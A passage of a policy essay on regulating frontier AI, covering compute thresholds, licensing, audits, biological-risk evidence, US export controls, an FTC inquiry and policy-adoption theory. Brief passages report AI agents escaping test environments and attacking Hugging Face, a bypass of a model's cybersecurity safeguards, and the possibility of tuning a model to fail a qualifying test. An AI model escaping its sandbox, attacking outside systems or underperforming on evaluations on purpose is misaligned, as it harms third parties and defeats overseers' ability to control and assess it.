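That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and well under half of the 10<sup>26</sup> in Biden's revoked executive order, which SB 53 also uses. The model is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but falls below the American threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

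Neither government meant its threshold to be final. Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace the threshold with a better definition. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below 10<sup>25</sup>, and it must keep the criteria up to date. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since it gives an office with few staff a clear cutoff for which models to examine.

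Compute was a sensible choice when legislators made it. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers had found that the model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute and data increase, so officials could guess roughly what a large training run would produce. Such runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so only a few companies could attempt them, and the runs were hard to hide.

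Efficiency gains weaken the link between training compute and capability. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model as capable as the largest Llama 3.1 would then need about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after one year and 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. The second figure is below the European threshold, although the model's capability, and any danger that comes with it, would be the same.

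Reasoning at run time also weakens training compute as a measure of what a model can do. A model in use performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so working through a problem in 10,000 tokens before answering takes a hundred times as much computation as a 100-token reply, and often produces a better answer. None of that computation counts as training compute. The extra training that teaches a model to reason can count, and SB 53 expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. The EU refers to "cumulative" training compute, a phrase Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. He wrote in early 2025, amid disputed reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing developers. His criticism of thresholds holds even if those reports were wrong, because it requires only that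 some of the improvement come from sources other than larger pretraining runs.

Critics also disagree about which way a threshold should move. Guha and colleagues expect regulators to lower it repeatedly as small models improve. Ball worries that a fixed number will come to cover ordinary models from small firms, which is a reason to raise it. Each is right for a different purpose, and one number cannot serve both. Regulators who want to catch every model that could do a particular kind of damage have to lower the threshold as methods improve, but those who want to single out the handful of companies at the frontier have to raise it as those companies build larger models.

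Developers may also avoid a rule by staying just outside whatever threshold it sets. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just under the limit. A developer could similarly stop training slightly short of a threshold, or adjust a model to fail a qualifying test while keeping the underlying ability. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators sometimes want avoidance, as when a company builds a less dangerous system to escape the rule.

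### Licensing

A licence permits something that is otherwise illegal. Before selling a vaccine in the United States, a company must give the FDA its laboratory and clinical results and a draft label, then wait for a decision. The FDA may also inspect its factory. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the Senate to set up an agency that would license advanced AI in a broadly similar way. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed an independent body that would license companies to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models.

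The FDA already licenses narrower kinds of AI. By August 2024, it had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. Each device has a medical purpose, so the agency knows what to test and on whom. Updates are still a problem. The FDA has begun to explore letting manufacturers get certain planned changes approved in advance, but this would not cover using a device in a new setting or on a new group of patients.

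A frontier model has no specific purpose to guide the licensing tests. An agency would also have to decide which of the model's frequent updates were large enough to need a new licence. A low threshold would leave it spending its time on minor revisions, while a high one would let the model in use become increasingly different from the one it had licensed.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must carry out. They argue that it fits frontier models less well than drugs, partly because a model is a less stable product and passes through several companies' hands. They also stress deep uncertainty about harms. A drug trial needs an outcome to measure,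 and the worst outcomes of AI may be ones that nobody thought to look for. Misuse of a model can also hurt people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it.

They conclude that approval might become workable later, with better evaluations and experience with less demanding forms of AI regulation. This is more useful than rejecting approval outright, because it suggests working on those first.

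The other common objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Guha and colleagues point to pharmaceuticals, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.1 billion, and to evidence that lobbying by physicians makes states more likely to license health occupations. The objection is stronger because a leading AI company was among those asking for licences. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have spared small firms by licensing only platforms with very large user numbers and sales. But such a rule would have missed OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, when the company was still fairly obscure.

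Studies of occupational licensing have found higher prices and less movement between jobs, but also better care after states began licensing health occupations such as midwifery. For frontier AI, the effects of licensing would depend largely on the threshold at which it applies. A company that can pay for one of the largest training runs can probably afford the paperwork, though delays could cost it more. The heaviest burden might fall on developers that release their model weights, because they would have to show that a model stays safe after others modify it.

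Guha and colleagues advise against a new "superagency" for AI. They count eight federal bodies that already regulate some use of AI, from medical devices to job applications, and expect a new agency to duplicate their work or conflict with them. They also suggest that companies and regulators test products together in supervised pilots, known as regulatory sandboxes, before any licensing begins. The point about duplication is persuasive for AI in general but less so for frontier models, because none of the eight is responsible for preventing a model from helping someone cause a catastrophe.

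### Auditing

Financial auditing relies on one set of rules for how companies prepare their accounts and another for how auditors check them. Both took a long time to develop. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American regulators made them compulsory for public companies only after the crash of 1929. The profession then largely regulated itself until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards and inspect auditors. The board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022.

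New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, before it had specified what auditors should calculate. It delayed enforcement twice while people sought clarification, and finally settled on comparing selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Auditors have no comparably simple measure of whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

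Standards bodies are working on AI, but they are slow. The FBI and NIST began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but a standard for describing fingerprint ridges did not follow until 1986, even though fingerprints, unlike AI, did not change in that time.

Cybersecurity auditors avoid this problem in a certification called SOC 2. The auditor checks whether a company has set up internal controls and follows them, without judging it against detailed technical rules. An auditor of a frontier developer would similarly check whether it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework and acted on the results. Auditors could start doing this now. However, the audit would be only as strict as the framework, so a company with an undemanding one would pass easily.

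Auditors also need to be independent of the company they review, both financially and in what they can examine. Audits are more accurate when the company neither picks nor pays the auditor, but even an auditor with no conflict of interest can fail if the company controls what it sees. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, HireVue appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions that its auditors asked and later hired a political consultancy to lobby for New York's audit law.

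Guha and colleagues recommend exploring public oversight of private auditors rather than having the government do all the auditing, because no agency has the staff for that. They offer the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as an imperfect model.

Illinois's SB 315 mandates annual audits starting in 2028, whereas California's SB 813 lets developers ignore the auditors that the state designates. Before the first Illinois audits, there is probably too little time for experts to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, if the history of fingerprinting is any guide, but enough to work out how to check a company's procedures. A developer may also revise its models dozens of times between audits, so an auditor will learn more from how the company makes its decisions than from any single version. The history of HireVue suggests that Illinois officials should pay at least as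 much attention to what auditors are allowed to see as to who they are.

### Biological weapons as a test of mismatch

Guha and colleagues open with an example to show that an alarming risk can lead to a badly aimed rule. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and pointed the students towards companies and laboratories that might help. After newspapers covered the exercise, there were calls to license or restrict large models. In an appendix, Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers on the subject with Wikipedia's content and found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers.

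If someone planning an attack could find the same information elsewhere, restricting models would do little to stop them. They would still need materials and a laboratory, so Guha and colleagues would look first at laboratories that do not screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and at contractors that handle pathogens. They also recall the 2010 panic over amateur genetic engineering, which has so far proved much less dangerous than people feared.

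Wikipedia is no longer a good comparison for what models know, because models can now help troubleshoot experiments and an encyclopedia cannot. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by researchers led by Jasper Götting, consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its Claude Opus 4 model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. The company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out meaningful help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence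 that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Making a working weapon takes more than plans and quiz answers, and the best evidence on whether AI helps with the laboratory work favours the sceptics. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus, with either AI models or only the internet to help them. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Only four or five people finished in each group, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test the stronger models released since.

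No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shifts the concern from novices to experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders have limited means to check the assessment.

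It no longer seems safe to assume that models add almost nothing to what is freely available, though it remains unproven that they let amateurs build weapons. The case for screening orders of genetic material is as strong as it was in 2024, and arguably stronger, because screening works whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot or a textbook. But it is now harder to treat screening as a substitute for rules on models, because if models mainly help people who already have a laboratory, controls on laboratories and materials will miss some of those people.

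### What an imperfect instrument can still find out

Casper and colleagues think that people often use arguments about weak evidence against the wrong kind of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty about risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

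They apply this to compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a poor proxy for danger, which would matter a great deal if crossing a threshold barred a company from releasing its model. If crossing it only means registering, a mistake means that some company fills in forms unnecessarily, a risk they call "practically negligible".

Guha and colleagues are more concerned about paperwork, because registration could slow down the academics and open-source developers who produce much of what the public knows about large models. This objection is weak at a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since few universities could pay for a training run that large. It gets stronger if regulators lower the threshold to cover efficient small models, as Guha and colleagues expect them to.

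A better argument for requiring documentation is that companies otherwise have a reason not to record risks. Lawyers commonly advise firms to keep dangers out of emails and memos that an opponent could later put before a jury. A developer that follows this advice will know less about its own risks, and so will everyone else. If the law requires every frontier developer to document its tests and lets courts compare companies' records, leaving risks unrecorded is no longer the safe choice. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this general kind, including registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had only one fully in place, its AI safety institute. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added several at state level.

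The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by Guha and colleagues for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends adverse event reporting and third-party audits with government oversight, so that officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in capacity. Casper and colleagues also list both measures in some form. The two camps still disagree, mainly about registration and about how much harm a rule does while it is only partly working.

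That harm can be real, because an incomplete disclosure may reassure people who would otherwise keep asking questions, and a legislature that has passed one AI law may feel no urgency to pass another. Information also has to reach someone able to use it. The officials running the clinical trial registry could see which sponsors had broken the rules but still did not fine them.

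## The case for using existing law and regulators

Supporters of existing law respond to cases like the clinical trial registry by arguing that governments should enforce the statutes they have before inventing new instruments. Tech Policy Press' *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, an article by two progressive groups, says that key tools "sit idle". The survey behind it, the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), urges agencies to be ready to use all of them. Free-market groups also tend to prefer existing law, but because they want to avoid giving agencies more powers.

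### Four arguments for reuse

Many AI harms repeat older ones. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that in August 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its ordinary power over deceptive business practices to bring a case against a company called Automators for making untrue claims about its AI tools. Ganesh (2024), in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, looks at the history of steamboat accidents, air pollution, unsafe aircraft and misleading drugs. Governments have repeatedly had to see through hype and assign responsibility among many contributors, and Ganesh finds that registration, licensing, inspection and bans on false advertising remain robust tools for doing so. On this view, AI is familiar enough that governments need not wait to regulate it, and they can improve their first rules as they learn.

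Existing tools also have known failures and settled case law. The FTC has spent decades using a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices to sue companies that handled customers' data carelessly. LawAI reports that most of these cases ended in settlements requiring particular security practices and outside audits. In a few, companies had to delete models they had built from illegally collected data. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power over lax security in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, but in 2018 another threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A lawyer can use these decisions to predict what an FTC order might require of an AI developer, whereas a regulatory market would start with no such record.

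New regulators take years to staff, and companies or courts can undermine them in the meantime. Congress created the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, in 2002, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules protecting its members from dismissal, though the board survived. A new AI agency would also write its first rules when it knew least and depended most on developers for expertise. Companies can capture existing regulators too, but an agency that oversees many industries depends less on any one of them.

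Finally, regulating how AI is used targets harm more precisely than regulating models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* argues that policymakers should first identify the layer of AI where a risk arises, because any risk can justify sweeping oversight if they treat AI as a single object. In separate regulatory comments, the center recommends that agencies clarify how existing statutes apply and use waivers and pilot programmes to gather evidence. It also wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how developers design and train models, though this would require a new statute.

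In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel proposes that officials prove a problem exists before they regulate. They would need evidence of a serious market failure, a measurable goal, and a list of alternatives, including doing nothing and relying on current law. Broughel accepts that current law has gaps and that risks to humanity's survival may need more aggressive measures. Cost-benefit analysis gives little guidance on those risks, because a small chance of saving everyone can seem to justify almost any cost. His test suits biased software and data theft, which leave evidence, but evidence of a first catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

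In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) separates the use of AI from its development. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, considers regulating use feasible and already under way. He thinks attempts to constrain development worldwide will fail because inspectors have nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to look for, rival states will not accept a military disadvantage, and too many people benefit from AI for restraint to last. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from the outside as forecasting the weather.

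The model in that example is well short of the frontier. Training it on as much text as Llama 3.1 would take about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below even the European threshold. Koonin's argument is therefore stronger against a worldwide ban than against rules for the few companies that train the largest models. He would go beyond existing law for those companies by requiring them to document their models' capabilities, tests and incidents for a designated government body.

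### What American law already reaches

People injured by a defective product can sue its maker. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, expressly covers software. Such suits mostly come after the injury and cannot recover more than the company can pay. These limits are one reason for proposals to change how tort law handles catastrophes. Sector regulators can act earlier within their own fields, as the FDA does with medical devices.

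In a 2024 study, LawAI applied a more demanding test: whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, frontier model training and model release. It concluded that, in short, they could not. The study covered eleven groups of powers, and the table shows those it found most promising.

| Authority | What it could do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training, security and test results | Earlier surveys were snapshots of an industry, not continuing reports, and the Act lapses unless Congress renews it |
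| Export controls | Require licences to send chips, and perhaps unpublished model weights, abroad | They generally do not cover published software, and wider use raises free-speech objections |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Make cloud companies identify foreign customers | It needs a declared emergency and a foreign party, and exempts "informational materials" |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require contractors to follow safety practices or accept audits | A company can turn down federal money |
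| FTC Act | Secure settlements that impose safeguards, and compel companies to answer industry studies | It works case by case and exists mainly to protect consumers |

Some old statutes could in theory give the government much broader powers over AI. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate scarce materials, so the government could reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions. No president has used that power since the Cold War. In an emergency, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut down certain devices that emit radio waves. The definition arguably covers data centres, but nobody has ever invoked the provision.

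A less dramatic section of the Defense Production Act may be more useful. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust suit, but this section gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggests that such an agreement could set how quickly training runs grow in size. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its development. Companies that wanted to slow down could use this existing law if the president agreed.

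### How far old statutes stretch

Export controls show how fast a government can act under an existing power. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. When Nvidia later redesigned its chips to get around a general rule, the department took about a year to close the gap, and it waived the normal 30-day wait before the new rule took effect.

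On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used such a letter on AI models themselves. He ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company believed officials had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it called the weakness narrow and the response disproportionate. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners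 from the Mythos 5 licence requirement.

Few new statutes could have produced such a quick result, but the letter's legal basis was doubtful. It relied partly on a power over emerging technologies that Congress granted in 2018. An expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before. Mondaq points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this authority. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter itself covered foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued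 to overturn the letter.

This episode weakens the argument from settled case law, because an old instrument is predictable only while officials use it in roughly the same way as before. Businesses had relied on the three advisory opinions for years, and the department departed from them in a single letter.

The end of Chevron deference makes it riskier for the government to stretch existing statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive and must respect discretion that Congress has clearly delegated. An agency that applies a law from 1938 or 1950 to frontier AI must therefore persuade a court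 that its reading is the best one, not just a reasonable one. The effect on export controls is less certain, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

*Loper Bright* is a good reason for Congress to grant clear powers over frontier AI, but not for giving those powers a new form. Congress could delegate authority for a conventional licence as explicitly as for a regulatory market, and a vague statute would leave either one vulnerable to legal challenge.

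### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is now testing an old authority on the leading AI laboratories. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and attacked outside computers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for an attack on Hugging Face.

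*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency had issued subpoenas. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

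The inquiry has already shown one advantage of existing law, since the FTC could demand internal documents without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the incidents in terms that fit ordinary law, telling Reuters that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do.

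Winning a case would be harder. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, is not a typical consumer. Deception may be easier to prove because it requires only a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers. That may be why the FTC's subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports.

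The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. If this inquiry leads to enforcement, the most likely outcome is a settlement that requires audits, as in the data security cases.

Consumer law fits another recent case much better. In mid-October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Children who use a chatbot are consumers, and courts have long dealt with products that injure children.

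### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has been the main trial of this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the preference for regulating AI where people use it back to 2018. A government white paper made it the national strategy in March 2023. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and finance, would apply common principles to AI in their own fields, with no new statute. In the white paper, the government considered it premature to take specific action on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

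Four regulators had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their digital work. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, had found that regulators lacked money and AI expertise, and coordinated poorly. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". A medical regulator could examine a diagnostic tool, but nobody had the job of supervising how a company trained the general-purpose model it was built on.

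Ministers came to share some of this doubt. Shortly before hosting an international AI safety summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that Britain should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". His government's new AI Safety Institute could not compel developers to cooperate. In February 2024, the government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but kept its existing approach for the time being.

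Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it then introduced no bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment, particularly from the United States, and note that companies might leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply with rules unique to it. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

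Governments of both main parties decided that frontier models would need more than the existing regulators, but neither legislated. This suggests that a government can easily keep relying on existing law after it has stopped believing that the law is enough. It is little evidence of how well those regulators have handled biased hiring software or faulty medical tools, which was the job ministers gave them.

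### Development without a regulator

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. No hospital, bank or employer was using them, so no sector regulator had a reason to watch them. Criminal law forbids breaking into computers, but prosecutors generally have to prove that a person intended it.

Sector regulators are also badly placed to find the cause of a harm that appears only after release, because each sees the incidents in its own field, while the cause may be a flaw in one model that many fields use. Ganesh argues that the old tools remain sound but recommends that governments consider a single body to record AI-related harms across sectors. Ganesh also accepts that some problems, such as tracing responsibility through open-source development, are new and may need new measures.

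Ritchie and colleagues have the best answer to the claim that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of models. Drug companies must show that a medicine is sufficiently safe before selling it, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have separate duties. Both fields regulate the product as well as its use. Frontier developers, like drug companies and aircraft makers, control safeguards that their customers cannot apply, so these precedents support rules for developers too.

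*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a gap remains because no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is broadly right about the United States but overstated for Europe, where the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. SB 53 and the FTC Act could work together, since a published safety framework is a public claim that the FTC might call deceptive if the developer ignored it. But a developer that published a weak framework and followed it would not have deceived anyone.

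## How policy entrepreneurs get an instrument adopted

Closing that gap would take new legislation, and a good proposal can wait years before any legislature takes it up. The best-known explanation of why some proposals eventually get through comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after studying the US federal government. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that Kingdon built directly on Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model, which holds that problems and solutions arise separately, and applied that idea to national politics.

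### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently of one another. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define them in roughly these terms:

- The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention.
- The policy stream contains the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government are developing.
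- The political stream contains the conditions that make politicians more or less willing to act, such as an election result or the national mood.

The streams move at different speeds. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that attention jumps quickly from one issue to another, while a solution involving major change takes years or decades to develop. Officials who start looking for a solution after a crisis has begun will usually run out of time. Kingdon pictured the policy stream as a "primeval soup" in which specialists propose, criticise and modify ideas. An idea survives if it could work as intended and enough people in the field can accept it. Its supporters "soften up" colleagues who would reject it on first hearing.

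A policy window opens when people are paying close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Cairney compares this to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that invests time, money or reputation in getting a policy adopted. While the window is open, the entrepreneur tries to bring these three conditions together by persuading politicians that a solution the entrepreneur has favoured for years is the answer to the problem they are currently worried about. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone has used them, so most attempts fail.

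Kingdon's model is popular partly because it is loose. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later accounts of the theory, but only 334 whose abstracts claimed to apply it. An earlier review complained that scholars used Kingdon's terms without sharing his definitions. It is also easy to say that a policy window was open or closed once a bill has passed or failed. The model is therefore more useful for listing the conditions that must come together than for predicting when they will.

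Researchers also disagree about how much entrepreneurs can achieve through skill. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies of smaller governments suggest entrepreneurs there can sometimes help create their own opportunities. That is encouraging for people who want rules for frontier AI, because most of their success in the United States has been at the state level.

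### From an idea to a bill

An entrepreneur first has to frame the problem. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where people can understand the same problem in several ways. More evidence reduces uncertainty but does not settle which interpretation will prevail. Anti-smoking campaigners had excellent science, but they also talked about harm to children, calculated the economic cost and called smoking an epidemic. AI is unusually ambiguous. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers could count as a defective product, an accessory to a crime or a threat to national security, and each description leads to a different policy tool.

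Someone must then turn the general idea into a bill, which legislators and their staff have little time to do. Drafting also exposes questions that a research paper can leave open. Advocates who wrote a model federal bill on AI safety, for example, found that people kept asking which department would run the office they proposed. NIST was an obvious candidate, but they learned from its staff that the agency was not a regulator and did not want to become one.

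A draft bill needs a sponsor willing to commit time and reputation to it, and a jurisdiction where it could pass. Supporters of frontier AI rules pursued them in California partly because Congress had passed none and partly because many frontier AI companies are based there.

After that, the entrepreneur may have to wait. Political interest in AI safety fell sharply between the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests using such periods to prepare blueprints for rules that are not yet politically possible, so that the blueprints are ready when an incident revives interest. Entrepreneurs can also offer policies that reduce AI risks while serving goals governments already have, such as preparing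 for cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Whittlestone insists that such policies must genuinely serve those goals.

### What moves state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested framing on legislators. They worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and each office received one of six versions at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Half the versions stressed economic and technological competition, and the other half stressed ethics.

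The researchers counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the material or the webinar registration link, or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30%, which still supports their conclusion that stories work about as well as expertise. The two frames did equally well. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage.

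These increases are proportional, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. Clicking also takes almost no effort, and the click may come from an aide who found the story interesting.

Some evidence suggests that legislators' interest does not carry over to their positions. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in which three lobbyists gave policy expertise to members of two state legislatures. The information had no detectable effect on two public measures of the legislators' positions, but it did have an effect when a legislative staffer supplied it. The finding concerns lobbyists and not AI, but a policy entrepreneur would be wise to spend less effort on emailing legislators and more on the staff whom legislators trust.

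*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines what happens once a bill exists, drawing on a survey of legislators from late 2021 to early 2022 and a study of AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. Of the legislators surveyed, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They differed by party on which tools to use. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support expanding the government's own AI expertise.

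Only 129 of 7,355 offices, or about 2%, answered the survey, and the people who answered were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. The sample was also somewhat more Republican than the legislatures as a whole. The survey is therefore better evidence of differences between the parties than of how many legislators wanted regulation.

The case studies are more informative about tactics. Jacobson and colleagues coin the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy subsystem in which to pursue a bill. A policy subsystem is the officials, interest groups and habits of thought that surround one field, such as insurance or criminal justice. Because AI belongs to no single field, an entrepreneur can attach a bill to whichever field is politically easiest. Venue shopping, by contrast, means choosing between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

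Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessment, software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release, shows how reframing a bill can help it pass. A trade association for bail insurers, whose business the tools threatened, was central to drafting the bill. The original version would have required proof that the tools were free of bias. When opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct, the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued instead that citizens should be able to see inside a "black box". A civil liberties witness mentioned an earlier lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, and the debate shifted from how government treats defendants to how it uses technology. The bill passed unanimously.

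In 2019, Illinois passed a bill with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, legislators considered requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against this proposal, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of tool can trigger partisanship, and that agreement on notices and consent forms may be a "pseudo-consensus" that hides disagreement about stronger measures.

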